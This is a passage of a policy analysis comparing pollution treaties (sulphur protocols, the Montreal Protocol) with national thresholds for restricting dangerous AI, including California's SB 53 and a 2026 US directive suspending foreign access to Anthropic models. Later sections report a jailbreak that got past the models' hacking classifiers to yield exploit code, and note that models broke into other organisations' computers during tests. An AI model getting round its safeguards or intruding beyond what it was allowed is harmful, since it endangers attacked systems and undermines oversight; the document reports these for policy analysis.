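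Mäler had no direct estimates of the damage in money, so he inferred it from what governments were already doing. If a government pays $50 for the last tonne of sulphur it removes, and half of that tonne would have landed at home, it must value the damage at $100 for each tonne that lands there. This method assumes that every government gives no weight to damage abroad and understands its own losses, so the results cannot show that governments are selfish. A low estimate may also reflect a government's ignorance of the damage. West Germany resisted controls until the early 1980s, when reports of dying forests turned it into one of their main supporters. An estimate based on its earlier behaviour would have made its losses from acid rain look small.

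Mäler and Aart de Zeeuw extended the game in *The acid rain differential game* (1998) to soils that can neutralise acid until their buffer runs out. In their model, deposition always eventually settles at the level the soil can absorb, but the amount of buffer left by then varies. Countries that agree late can therefore reach the right limit and still have poorer soil than if they had agreed earlier.

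Side payments could also help with AI thresholds. In the worked example, the host does not restrict a model with a 4% chance of being dangerous. If it did, it would lose about 0.37 on balance and everyone else would gain about 3.37, in units of C. Any payment between those amounts would leave both sides better off. However, victims would be paying a country not to endanger them, which many would consider unjust, and developers might build dangerous models to be paid for withholding them.

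The economist Scott Barrett thinks that dividing the gains from cooperation is easier than getting countries to join a treaty and keep their promises when no higher authority can enforce it. In *International Cooperation and the International Commons* (Barrett 2000), he explains that if cooperation produces a total gain, side payments can make every country better off than it would be without cooperation.

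### A flat 30% cut

The first sulphur treaty was the *Protocol to the 1979 Convention on Long-range Transboundary Air Pollution* (1985), adopted in Helsinki. It required each member to cut its sulphur emissions "or their transboundary fluxes" by at least 30% from 1980 levels by 1993. The option to cut fluxes allowed a country to comply by moving its pollution away from its borders. The treaty included neither side payments nor a calculation of who polluted whom.

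An equal percentage cut is easy to negotiate and to check, but it is far from the joint optimum, because a tonne of sulphur that falls into the Atlantic counts the same as one that falls into a Norwegian lake with little lime to neutralise it. Mäler's optimum included cuts of 2% and 86%, so a flat 30% cut was much too small for some countries and too large for others.

Twenty-one countries joined the protocol, but Britain, which lost the most in Mäler's game, did not. In July 1985 a member of Parliament asked whether the government would join the "30 per cent. club". The minister, William Waldegrave, replied that Britain aimed to make the same cut by the end of the 1990s, several years after the protocol's deadline. He added that this would bring its total reduction since the 1970 peak to 47% (Hansard, 1985). The protocol gave Britain no credit for the cuts it had made before 1980.

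According to InforMEA, a United Nations portal on environmental treaties, the members had together cut emissions by more than 50% by 1993, exceeding what they had promised. Every member met the target, and eleven cut emissions by at least 60%.

### Did the 1985 protocol change anything?

Such good compliance can mean that a treaty worked or that it required little. Most economists who have examined the protocol favour the second explanation. France was replacing oil-fired power stations with nuclear ones, and its emissions had already fallen by more than 30% when it signed. In much of eastern Europe, emissions fell because industry collapsed after 1989. Britain's emissions had also fallen by more than 30% by 1993, although it had refused to join. If governments only promised what they already intended to do, the protocol recorded their selfish optimum and did not move them towards the joint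 one.

Isaksen (2018), in *Have international pollution protocols made a difference?*, identifies three problems that make such treaties hard to evaluate: self-selection, spillovers and aggregate data. Governments that already plan to cut emissions are more likely to join, which makes a treaty look more effective than it is. The river treaties have the same problem. Spillovers can make a treaty look less effective. If members' demand for cleaner technology makes it cheaper for everyone, non-members cut emissions too, and comparing the two groups misses part of what the treaty achieved. Aggregate national data combine the effects of policy with those of recessions and changes of fuel.

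Isaksen tried to estimate how emissions would have developed if countries had not ratified the sulphur protocol and two similar ones on other pollutants. Unlike most earlier researchers, she found that the protocols caused sizeable reductions. Her estimate deserves weight because it deals more directly with self-selection. But most of the recorded fall could still have had other causes, and the French and British figures suggest that much of it did. The protocol probably sped up some countries' cuts without coming close to the joint optimum.

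### Critical loads and the 1994 protocol

The second sulphur protocol, which governments signed in Oslo in 1994, based its cuts on the damage sulphur caused rather than on the amount emitted. A critical load is the amount of deposition that an ecosystem can absorb without significant harm, as far as scientists can tell. Thin soil over granite has a lower critical load than soil rich in lime. Scientists divided Europe into grid squares and estimated the critical load for each. The negotiators then used a computer model to look for the cheapest set of national cuts that would close 60% of the gap between actual deposition and the critical loads.

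Unlike the flat cut, this method directs cuts to the countries where removing sulphur prevents the most harm for its cost, and it protects ecosystems equally, whether they are in the polluting country or abroad. It does this without putting a price on a foreign lake. For damage to nature, this is a foreign weight of 1. An AI threshold could work similarly if states agreed on a level of added danger that no country should have to accept, and then worked back to the capabilities that would exceed it.

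The resulting ceilings, which applied in 2000, 2005 and 2010, varied widely. Germany had to cut its emissions by 83% from 1980 levels by 2000, while Greece and Portugal had to do almost nothing. Britain joined this time and accepted a cut of 80%, almost exactly its share in Mäler's optimum, but with a deadline of 2010.

The pattern of the cuts was therefore much closer to the joint optimum than before. It is less clear whether the protocol caused them. Britain had privatised its electricity industry, which was switching from coal to gas, and a European Community directive already limited emissions from its large power stations. Michael Finus and Sigve Tjøtta later found that the ceilings generally required no larger cuts than each country would have chosen in its own interest. Setting different targets for different countries may have done more to persuade governments to sign than to change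 what they emitted. Governments can use critical loads to set targets, but critical loads give a selfish government no new reason to meet them.

### Equal treatment in Nordic permits

Denmark, Finland, Norway and Sweden changed the rules their authorities follow when deciding whether to permit a polluting activity. Under Article 2 of *The Nordic Environmental Protection Convention (and Protocol)* (1974), a nuisance in another member state "shall be equated with a nuisance" in the state where the activity takes place. A Norwegian authority considering a paper mill on the Swedish border must therefore count a ruined Swedish fishery as it would a Norwegian one.

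In the model's terms, this sets the foreign weight on harm to 1. But Article 2 does not mention benefits, so an authority could still ignore foreign customers who would lose if it refused a permit. If the host in the worked example followed such a rule for all foreign harm, its threshold would be 0.8/(0.8 + 99), or about 0.8%. That is slightly stricter than the global threshold of 1%, because the host would count all the harm but only its own share of the cost.

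The rule also protects only members. If the host's treaty partners bore 30% of the worldwide harm and the host still ignored everyone else, it would count 40% of the harm, including its own share, and its threshold would be about 2%. A treaty that covers less than half of the potential victims can therefore remove most of the gap between the national and global thresholds.

The convention also lets people in one member state challenge a permit in another, on the same terms as residents there, and claim compensation under rules at least as favourable as those for locals. Each state appoints a supervisory authority to represent its environmental interests in the others' proceedings. This authority receives the documents, can ask for more technical information and can sometimes appeal. Complaints from neighbouring states' politicians seem to have mattered for American paper mills, and the convention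 makes raising such concerns part of an official's job. If a government itself is deciding on an activity that would cause considerable nuisance across the border, either state can demand an opinion from a joint commission, and the government must wait for that opinion before deciding.

Buns finds that it had hardly any consequences within the region. By the early 1980s, Nordic environmental officials were not following its principles and were generally unaware of them. Buns cites a 1981 letter to the Nordic Council of Ministers as an example, but one letter is limited evidence about permit decisions in four countries. Nordic environmental agencies already worked together and could settle problems informally, which partly explains why the rule had so little effect. It is therefore hard to tell whether it failed or was seldom needed.

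Buns argues that the governments' main purpose was to extend the convention to the rest of Europe, so that Norwegians and Swedes could sue in Britain and West Germany over sulphur from those countries. They promoted it in the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a forum of mostly rich countries. Britain opposed equal access to its courts, West Germany rejected any binding duty to compensate foreigners, and Spain worried about its sovereignty. In November 1974, the OECD adopted a weaker recommendation, which encouraged countries to base their actions on non-discrimination but did not oblige them to.

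Four friendly countries that all polluted one another thus accepted a foreign weight of 1, which counts harm abroad the same as harm at home. Upwind countries such as Britain and West Germany would not accept it, because they would mostly have been defendants. States that host leading AI developers are in a similar position and would have reason to resist such a rule unless they also feared models from abroad.

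### Ozone: a treaty that paid at home

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were once common in refrigerators and spray cans. In 1974 two chemists, Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, proposed that these gases rise into the upper atmosphere and destroy ozone, which shields people from ultraviolet radiation. The United States, which used almost half of the world's CFCs, banned most CFC sprays in 1978. In 1987 it led the negotiations for the Montreal Protocol, which required industrial countries to halve their use of CFCs by 1998 and to freeze their use of halons, related chemicals found in fire extinguishers.

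The EPA's *Regulatory Impact Analysis* (1988) compared acting alone with acting under a treaty. It counted benefits to Americans only:

| | United States acts alone | Other countries join |
|---|---|---|
| Benefits | 1,373 | 3,575 |
| Costs | 21 | 21 |
| Net benefits | 1,352 | 3,554 |

*Billions of 1985 dollars, for people born before 2075.*

Nearly all of the benefit comes from avoided skin cancer deaths, which the EPA valued at $3 million each and discounted at 2% a year. The total depends heavily on that rate, but even at 6%, the cancer deaths avoided under a treaty were worth about twelve times the costs.

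These figures also imply that even a government that cared only about Americans should have set a very low threshold for restricting CFCs. Suppose CFCs would either do the damage the EPA estimated or do none. Such a government should then have restricted them on its own if it thought the chance of damage was above 21/1,373, or about 1.5%. With other countries taking part, the threshold falls to about 0.6%.

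Sunstein (2007), in *Of Montreal and Kyoto*, attributes the Montreal Protocol's success mainly to its domestic costs and benefits for the United States. The United States rejected the 1997 Kyoto Protocol on climate change, for which prominent estimates showed costs to Americans well above the benefits. Domestic costs and benefits alone could explain both decisions, without any change in the government's concern for foreigners.

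The EPA completed its analysis eleven months after the United States signed, so those exact numbers cannot have determined the American position, but similar ones did matter. The National Security Archive's *Ronald Reagan, Climate Hero* (2024) describes an internal White House analysis that helped settle the debate within the administration by showing that the costs of doing nothing far exceeded the costs to industry. President Reagan, usually an opponent of regulation, sided with the State Department and the EPA against members of his Cabinet.

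Projections of the ozone layer mostly explain why the United States wanted a treaty even though acting alone was worth so much. Without any controls, the layer would have shrunk by 15.7% by 2050, compared with 10.4% if only the United States acted and 1.9% under the treaty. By 2100, the losses would have been 50% without controls, 49% with American cuts alone and 1.2% under the treaty. American cuts alone would have delayed some of the loss for a few decades, but growing use elsewhere would then have cancelled almost all of the gain.

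Self-interest also influenced what the United States proposed. In 1983 it asked other countries to ban CFC sprays, as it had already done, so the proposal would have cost it almost nothing. Britain, home to the large CFC exporter Imperial Chemical Industries, argued for caution. By 1987 the Americans wanted a cut of 95% and the Europeans a freeze, and they settled on a 50% cut. Governments negotiating AI thresholds may also start by proposing whatever their own developers already do.

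The protocol's benefits also exceeded its costs for the world as a whole. Sunstein, using figures based on a Canadian study, puts the global net benefit up to 2060 at about $900 billion. This is less than the EPA's figure for the United States alone because the global estimate covers a shorter period and values each avoided death at about $1 million, a third of the value the EPA used. Subtracting one estimate from the other therefore doesn't give the benefit to foreigners.

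### Why the protocol enforced itself

In *Environment and Statecraft*, Barrett argues that a treaty must be self-enforcing to succeed because no higher authority can enforce it, meaning that each member must prefer to remain and comply, and the members must be willing to carry out any punishment they threaten. He concludes that most treaties fail to change states' behaviour appreciably, but counts the Montreal Protocol among the few that succeed.

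The Montreal Protocol bans trade in the controlled chemicals between members and non-members. When few countries have joined, an outsider loses little from the ban. Once most of the large markets have joined, an outsider can no longer trade CFCs with them, and joining becomes the better choice. Barrett compares this to a coordination game, in which each player wants to do what most of the others do. Each country would still like others to bear the cost of reducing pollution, but the trade ban makes leaving more expensive than staying.

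A treaty of this kind needs a critical mass of participants at the start. The Montreal Protocol could take effect only after at least eleven countries, accounting for two-thirds of world consumption of the substances it controlled, had ratified it. This meant that no government had to accept the limits while most of the market remained outside the treaty.

The threat to ban trade was also credible because carrying it out served the members' interests. DuPont, the largest CFC producer, had warned that factories might relocate to countries outside an agreement. Banning trade with those countries reduced that risk and protected the market for substitutes. In the AI example, the host would accept the restriction on the 4% model if refusing meant losing more than 0.37 from reduced access to other countries' markets. But those countries would have to be willing to give up the host's models, including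 the useful ones. In *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* (2008), Barrett similarly warns that strong trade restrictions to address global warming may lack credibility and legitimacy.

A threat was not enough to persuade poorer countries to join. They had used little of the world's CFCs and wanted refrigerators, and China and India pointed out that countries with less than a quarter of the world's people had caused over 90% of the problem. Some governments may also have seen less benefit in joining because skin cancer mainly threatens people with light skin. The protocol gave developing countries ten more years before they had to make cuts. In 1990 the members added the Multilateral Fund, through which rich countries pay the extra costs of switching to other chemicals. Its first three-year budget was $160 million, with up to $80 million more if further countries, above all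 China and India, joined. India, which had planned to expand its CFC production, was among the countries that held back at first, as Inside Climate News recounts in *Why the Paris Climate Agreement Might be Doomed to Fail*. China and India had both joined by 1992.

Barrett argues that these payments by themselves add almost nothing to what a self-enforcing treaty can achieve, because someone has to make the rich countries pay. In his account, the fund extended cooperation to developing countries, and its success depended on the same incentives that kept the industrial countries cooperating.

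Barrett counts ozone depletion among problems that resemble a prisoner's dilemma, in which each country does best by letting the others act and all end up worse off. Sunstein disagrees, because the United States and several other countries gained by acting alone and cut their emissions early. Their disagreement depends largely on which countries one considers. The American figures support Sunstein, but they are little evidence about countries that saw small benefits at home, and those countries would eventually have undone the American cuts.

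### Controls that members can tighten

Scientists soon knew that the 50% cut was not enough to save the ozone layer. The protocol requires members to review the controls at least every four years with the help of expert panels. One panel assesses the atmosphere, another the effects on health and the environment, and a third the available technology and its cost. The third panel includes people from companies that use the chemicals, who can tell the members whether a substitute works.

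Members of the Montreal Protocol can tighten the limits on a chemical it already covers without asking every parliament to ratify the change. If they cannot reach consensus, a two-thirds majority is enough, provided it includes majorities of both the developing and the industrial countries. The decision then binds every member. Adding a new chemical still requires ratification. In 1990 the members agreed to phase out the main CFCs by 2000, and in 1992 they moved the date up to 1996 for industrial countries.

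This procedure may be the most useful part of the protocol for AI, since any capability threshold will soon need revision. But it lets a majority impose stricter limits on a country that disagrees. Governments accepted this for chemicals their industries were learning to replace, though they might not accept it for a technology they consider vital to their security.

### Measurement, science, substitutes and damage at home

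Each agreement depended on measuring the harm or its source. Governments can estimate sulphur emissions from the amount of fuel burned and the sulphur in it, so a country cannot easily hide the emissions of a large power station. CFCs stay in the air for decades, and monitoring stations can detect new emissions thousands of miles away. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned CFC were rising again, and they later traced much of the increase to eastern China. Emissions then fell quickly. AI capabilities leave no such trace, so other governments would have to rely on tests of the model, and a developer could keep its most capable models inside the company.

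Agreement about the science mattered as much. European governments dismissed American warnings about ozone as late as 1985, but the discovery that year of a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica and a major international assessment in 1986 made the warnings hard to dismiss. The sulphur negotiators used critical loads as a common map of the damage, but governments have no agreed estimate of the danger from AI.

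Substitutes reduced what a country would lose by restricting a pollutant unnecessarily. Power companies could fit equipment that removes sulphur from smoke, buy cleaner coal or burn gas. American chemical companies began to support international limits on CFCs in 1986, apparently after making progress with replacements, which they could expect to sell worldwide under a treaty. A dangerous AI capability may have no harmless substitute if the same skill is useful for both medicine and weapons. The nearest equivalent is a safeguard that blocks harmful requests and leaves the rest of the model available. It would lower C and so make every country's threshold stricter, including that of a selfish country.

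Ozone differs most clearly from the other cases in the damage done at home. The net benefit to Americans of acting alone on CFCs was about 64 times the cost. For the host in the worked example, facing a model that is certainly dangerous, the ratio is 9.9 to 0.8, or about 12. The host would have to bear about half of the worldwide harm, instead of a tenth, to have as strong a selfish reason to act as the United States had.

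## The United States: state laws, a federal order and a ban on foreign users

The United States had a strong domestic reason to restrict CFCs, but on AI it is closer to the host in the worked example, because its companies build most of the leading models. No single American threshold covers these models. California and New York have passed laws that describe the harm in deaths and dollars of damage, while two presidents have issued orders that describe it in terms of national security. In June 2026 the federal government barred all foreign nationals from using two models, apparently because it feared what some of those users might do.

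### Fifty deaths, wherever they occur

California enacted SB 53 in September 2025. The law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The definition applies only if the model contributes by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by escaping the control of its developer or user.

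The definition has no geographic limit, so 51 deaths in Lagos count the same as 51 in Los Angeles. If the law counted only Californians, an incident that killed people evenly across the world's population would have to kill about 10,000 before 50 of them counted. If it counted only Americans, the figure would be about 1,200. The law also counts deaths without converting them into money, so deaths in poorer countries do not count for less, as they do in the carbon models. The property test is less even-handed, because a cyberattack that wrecked a power grid might do more than $1 billion of damage in California but less than that in a poor country, where the same equipment serves more people and cost less to build.

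An earlier version of the bill required more than 100 deaths or serious injuries, according to an analysis for the California State Assembly. Lowering the threshold to 50 extended the law to smaller disasters but did not change whose deaths count toward it.

SB 53 can count foreign deaths with little burden on California because it mostly requires paperwork and does not stop anyone from releasing a model. It applies to developers who train models with more than 10^26 computing operations, and its main duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a safety framework, assess their models for catastrophic risk and publish summaries of the results. A law that restricted models would give the state more reason to discount harm abroad. If California bore 30% of the cost of a mistaken restriction but only 0.5% of the harm from a dangerous model, roughly its share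 of the world's population, a purely selfish state government would restrict a model only if the chance of danger was above about 38%.

The law also lets each large developer set its own capability thresholds, the levels at which a model could pose a catastrophic risk. It requires only that the risk be foreseeable and material. A developer could therefore count deaths anywhere in the world and still choose a lax threshold.

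Foreign governments may not learn of the danger either. Developers must report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. State officials may pass the reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and state agencies, but the law does not mention foreign governments. It also exempts the reports from public records requests. If people are in imminent danger, the developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. That could be a foreign police force, although the law does not clearly require developers to notify authorities abroad.

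New York's RAISE Act will take effect in 2027, a year after SB 53, according to *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations of the U.S. AI Industry?* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026). The bill that the legislature passed in June 2025 set the threshold for "critical harm" at 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. It covered only models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York, but it did not limit where the victims could be. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after lawmakers agreed to bring it closer to California's law.

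The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* points out that the original bill required harm to be a "probable consequence" of the developer's activities. That phrase could have mattered more than the bill's death threshold. A 4% chance of a catastrophe is foreseeable, but few people would call it probable, so a court that read the phrase literally could have excluded the unlikely disasters that account for most of the expected harm.

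### National security in two federal orders

President Biden's order of October 2023, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2023), required developers to tell the government about their most powerful models and the results of safety tests. It targeted models that could seriously threaten security, the national economy, or national public health or safety. A model that endangered only people abroad would have fitted this description poorly. President Trump revoked the order on his first day in office (Lewis Brisbois, *New Executive Order Sets Voluntary Framework for AI Oversight and Cybersecurity*).

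Trump issued his own order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, on 2 June 2026, after models had become much better at hacking. It instructs officials to develop a classified test of models' cyber capabilities and to decide at what level a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's own, designates models after consulting other officials. Developers can then choose to give the government access for up to 30 days before they release the model to other trusted partners, whom the government helps to select. The order rules out any compulsory licence.

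The order's stated aims are to protect American computer systems, stop adversaries from stealing American technology, and maintain American dominance in AI. It does not mention harm abroad. It bases designation on cyber capabilities alone, so a model would not be designated for being able to help someone start an epidemic.

| Text | Harm or capability that counts | Geographic limit on harm | Status |
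|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage | None | In force since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it | At least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage | None | Takes effect in 2027, with amendments |
| Federal order of 2023 | Serious risks to security, the economy, or public health or safety | Mostly national | Revoked in January 2025 |
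| Federal order of June 2026 | Advanced cyber capabilities, at a classified level | Not stated; the aims are national | Voluntary |

A policy with a national aim can still protect foreigners. The June order creates a clearinghouse through which agencies and companies find and repair software flaws, and repairing a widely used program protects hospitals in Poland as well as in Ohio. The review is also much cheaper than a ban, so even a selfish government has reason to use it often. Suppose it costs a fiftieth as much as the full restriction in the worked example and prevents a quarter of the harm. A selfish government should then review any model with more than about a 0.6% chance of being dangerous, whereas its threshold for a full restriction is 7.5%. A government that counted everyone equally would review any model above about 0.08%.

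### The framework and the bills

Officials had 60 days to write the voluntary framework. On 3 August the White House said it had met the deadline but did not publish the text, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. American allies were still waiting to see the framework.

People briefed on White House meetings described the framework in Axios' *Scoop: Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026). It excludes open models and covers closed models, whose developers keep the weights private, if they have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks. It does not clearly define either condition. It was also unclear whether any foreign government could become a trusted partner and get early access.

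The exclusion of open models matters a great deal for people abroad. A developer can monitor the users of a closed model and cut them off, but it cannot recall weights that people have already downloaded. The government may have reasoned, following the leakage argument, that reviewing American open models would achieve little while Chinese companies publish similar ones. Leakage is a reason to raise the threshold for open models, but it does not justify excluding all of them, however dangerous.

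The final text also lacked a process for publicly reporting incidents that advanced models cause before their release. Axios' *Scoop: Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines* (2026) connects this gap with a break-in at Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. Without public reports, a government depends on the company or Washington to tell it about an incident that harmed its residents.

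Congress has considered several replacements. In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan published a draft that would override state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The draft would also require audits of the leading developers twice a year. House Democrats rejected it within hours, Tech Times reported in *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). The FRONTIER Act followed in July. Restrepo (2026) describes it in *The FRONTIER Act Explained* as potentially the first comprehensive federal framework for frontier AI. In September, Senate negotiators were working on a draft that would override state laws, impose a duty of care on developers and let the government block unsafe models, according to Stan (2026) in *Senate AI bill would let Washington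 block unsafe models*. None of these proposals appears to have become law by early December.

A federal law that let the government block a release would do much more to prevent harm than California's SB 53. But if it overrode SB 53 and defined danger only as a threat to national security, the United States would lose its only definition of dangerous AI in force that covers deaths anywhere in the world.

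### Eighteen days without Fable 5

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of the same model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to a small number of approved organisations that use it to defend computer systems. The safeguards include classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that detect and block requests for help with hacking.

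Three days later, at 5:21 p.m. Eastern Time, the company received a directive from the Commerce Department. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), the directive required it to cut off access for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. The company could not check users' nationality in real time, so it turned both models off for everyone. Chow (2026), in *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic's newest AI models over security risks*, calls this the first export control on specific AI models. Earlier controls covered chips and chipmaking equipment.

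The letter cited national security but gave no details. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a jailbreak, a technique for getting around a model's safeguards. AsiaOne's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US order limiting foreign access* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the directive and that the Pentagon's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, defended it by arguing that some things matter more than revenue and company valuations. Anonymous sources suggested that the government feared a China-linked group would use the jailbreak to reach Mythos's hacking abilities, but The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5* treats this as unconfirmed.

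Anthropic complied but objected. It had seen the technique find only a few minor flaws, which were already public and which other companies' models could also find. It doubted that any developer could make a model impossible to jailbreak, so it thought applying the same standard across the industry would stop nearly all new releases. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted this done under a law with a transparent and fair process.

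The government reversed the decision in two steps. On 26 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had made significant progress and could give Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners". The letter did not change the restrictions on Fable 5, according to *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026). The first organisations to regain access were all American. The government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access to Fable 5 worldwide the next day.

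In return, according to The Next Web, Anthropic agreed to find and deal with security risks, contribute to standards for later models, and tell the government about malicious use. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) adds that the company trained a new classifier, which blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases but also blocks more harmless requests. The company also promised US agencies more early access to powerful models and their safeguards, quick notice of serious jailbreaks, and computing power for joint research. The published commitments on testing and notification are to the US government and do not give foreign governments the same access, although people abroad use the same models.

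### The security case for the order

Anthropic's description of Mythos 5 supports part of the government's case. The company considers it better at finding and exploiting software flaws than any other model and all but the most skilled people. Fable 5 has the same abilities, so its safety depends on its safeguards. Three days after the release, an official who learned that someone had bypassed those safeguards could not know what else the method might make possible.

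In a joint statement that month, intelligence agencies also warned leaders to prepare for AI-assisted attacks within months, not years, according to NTD's *AI-Powered Cyberattacks on Advanced Systems May Be Months Away, Intel Agencies Warn*. Banks are a particular concern because many depend on old, closely connected computer systems. Graylin and Rosenwasser, who oppose the order, still accept that such a model could give a hostile group a real advantage if its safeguards failed.

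A short suspension can also make sense on weaker evidence than a permanent ban, like the temporary emission cuts at Trail. A suspension is less burdensome than a ban, but it prevents only harm that would have occurred while it lasted. It therefore works best when the danger is greatest at the start, for instance when attackers have just learned of a flaw that the developer needs time to fix. That may have been the situation on 12 June.

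Later evidence weakens the case for the directive. The Amazon researchers whose report prompted it had got Fable 5 to identify several vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code exploiting one. Anthropic repeated the tests with other models. Several less capable ones, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried could write the exploit code. Anthropic had an interest in this result, but it also reports that government researchers tested the safeguards and found them extremely strong. The government has not published evidence to the contrary.

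Nationality was also a poor guide to who was dangerous. The order treated a British hospital the same as a hostile intelligence service, and it would have left an American criminal with access if the company had been able to separate its users. Britain's AI Security Institute had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before the release. The order's scope may partly reflect the law the government used. Export controls restrict transfers to foreigners and were not designed to recall a product from Americans, and the executive order ten days earlier had ruled out licensing. Officials who wanted to act within hours may have had no better legal option.

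### Why the order could be too strict

The selfish host in the worked example is too lax because its own residents bear most of the losses from a restriction. Under a ban on foreign users, those losses fall mostly on foreigners instead. The government still counts the attacks that foreigners might make on Americans, but has little reason to count the useful work that foreigners can no longer do.

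Suppose Americans bear 10% of the cost of a mistaken ban, mainly through the developer's lost sales, and 40% of the harm from a dangerous model, because hostile hackers often choose American targets. If C and H are 1 and 99 as before, the American threshold is 0.1/(0.1 + 39.6), or about 0.25%, which is a quarter of the global threshold of 1%. The United States would therefore ban foreigners from using a model with a 0.5% chance of being dangerous. The ban would halve the expected loss to Americans, from about 0.2 to 0.1, but double the expected loss to the world, from about 0.5 to 1.

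Giving more weight to foreigners would therefore make the government more lenient about this ban, although it makes the host stricter about restrictions that apply to everyone. If the United States gave foreigners a third of the weight of its own residents, its threshold for the ban would rise to about 0.7%. Foreigners would also lose some security under the ban, because people who defend computer systems use these models to find flaws before attackers do.

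Anthropic's comparison with other models is an argument about leakage. If other models could give an attacker nine-tenths of the same help, the American threshold for the ban would be about 2.5% and the global one about 9.2%. The order would then be hard to justify on any weighting unless officials thought the danger was fairly likely. But the comparison covers only what the Amazon researchers elicited. Leakage would be much lower for the abilities that only Mythos has, which the government had most reason to fear.

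Events after the order also fit the model. Anthropic could not exclude only foreign users, so Americans lost access as well. If this doubled the total cost of the ban, and the whole increase fell on the United States, the American threshold would jump from 0.25% to about 2.7%, slightly above the new global threshold of 2%. The ban would then have cost the United States much more than it had first seemed to, which could help explain why it lasted only 18 days. Other possible explanations are the new classifier and fear of losing ground to China while a leading American model was unavailable. Several news outlets suggested the latter, but no official has confirmed it.

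The order is weak evidence of how much weight the government gives to foreigners. Officials who counted everyone equally could have issued it if they thought the danger likely enough, or if they expected American systems to be the main target. The government published no estimate of the danger or of the harm the order would do abroad, and, as with the executive order, Circular A-4 would not have required one.

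The same government can therefore be too lax and too strict within a few weeks. Its June executive order imposed no requirements on American developers, who would have lost profits from them, while its directive abruptly cut off foreign customers, who cannot vote in the United States. OpenAI faced a milder restriction. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) reports that, at the government's request, the company first released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of approved customers. A country whose businesses depend on American models cannot tell from either case when it might lose access.

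### Reactions abroad

Foreign developers used the episode to advertise alternatives. The day after the order, the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2, which anyone can download and run, and promoted it as a model without borders. A day later, the city government of Rio de Janeiro published a model built on Qwen, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba. The Japanese company Sakana promoted its Fugu Ultra model as free of the risk of export controls.

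Graylin and Rosenwasser present these announcements as responses to the order. No one can train a leading model in a day, so the order could have influenced how the companies advertised their models and perhaps when they released them, but not their decision to build them. They also report that the share of Chinese open models on OpenRouter, a service that directs users' requests to different models, rose from under 2% in late 2024 to a majority in 2026. Most of that growth must have had causes other than the order, such as price.

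Still, their main argument is plausible. A government that has lost access to an American model overnight has a reason to build on one that Washington cannot turn off. If users abroad switch to open models, safeguards will be easier to remove and developers will be unable to watch for misuse. The ban could then increase the danger from foreign hackers that it was meant to reduce. That risk is another reason against a ban, and it would raise the threshold even for a government that cares only about Americans.

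The order also threatened the developers' own research. Graylin and Rosenwasser estimate that up to 70% of technical staff at leading American laboratories are foreign-born, and conclude that the ban shut most engineers out of their own companies' models. That conclusion is probably too strong, since some foreign-born engineers have become American citizens. But even if the ban shut out fewer engineers, they would include some of the people who find and fix flaws in the safeguards.

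### Who hears about a shared danger first

Encryption protects bank transfers and private messages in every country, but American agencies were the first to be told that AI might soon threaten it. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the NSA and a federal AI testing centre that they were making unexpectedly fast progress on the mathematics behind encryption. They had not broken it but believed that enough computing power might do so. The government asked the companies to pause the work, partly for fear that China would steal it. *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026) adds that any further research was to stay with a small team in close contact with the NSA. In December the agency publicly urged organisations to upgrade their encryption, which also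 helps people abroad. The months of secrecy before then left other governments less time to prepare, and the NSA, which knew of the danger, also gathers intelligence by breaking foreign codes.

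## The European Union: a law that counts harm in the Union, and its test after the 2026 break-ins

Most foreign governments learn about a danger posed by an American model only if the developer or the US government chooses to tell them. The European Union can demand the information under its AI Act of 2024, which applies to any company that offers a model in the EU, wherever the company is based. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' computers during tests. Since then, the European Commission, the EU's executive, has been trying to establish how far the law reaches.

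### How the Act designates a model

The Act covers general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks, and puts extra duties on those with "systemic risk". Under *Article 51*, in the European Commission's online edition of the Act, a model qualifies if it has high-impact capabilities or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. High-impact capabilities are those that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The standard is therefore relative and rises as the best models improve, whether or not the danger also rises.

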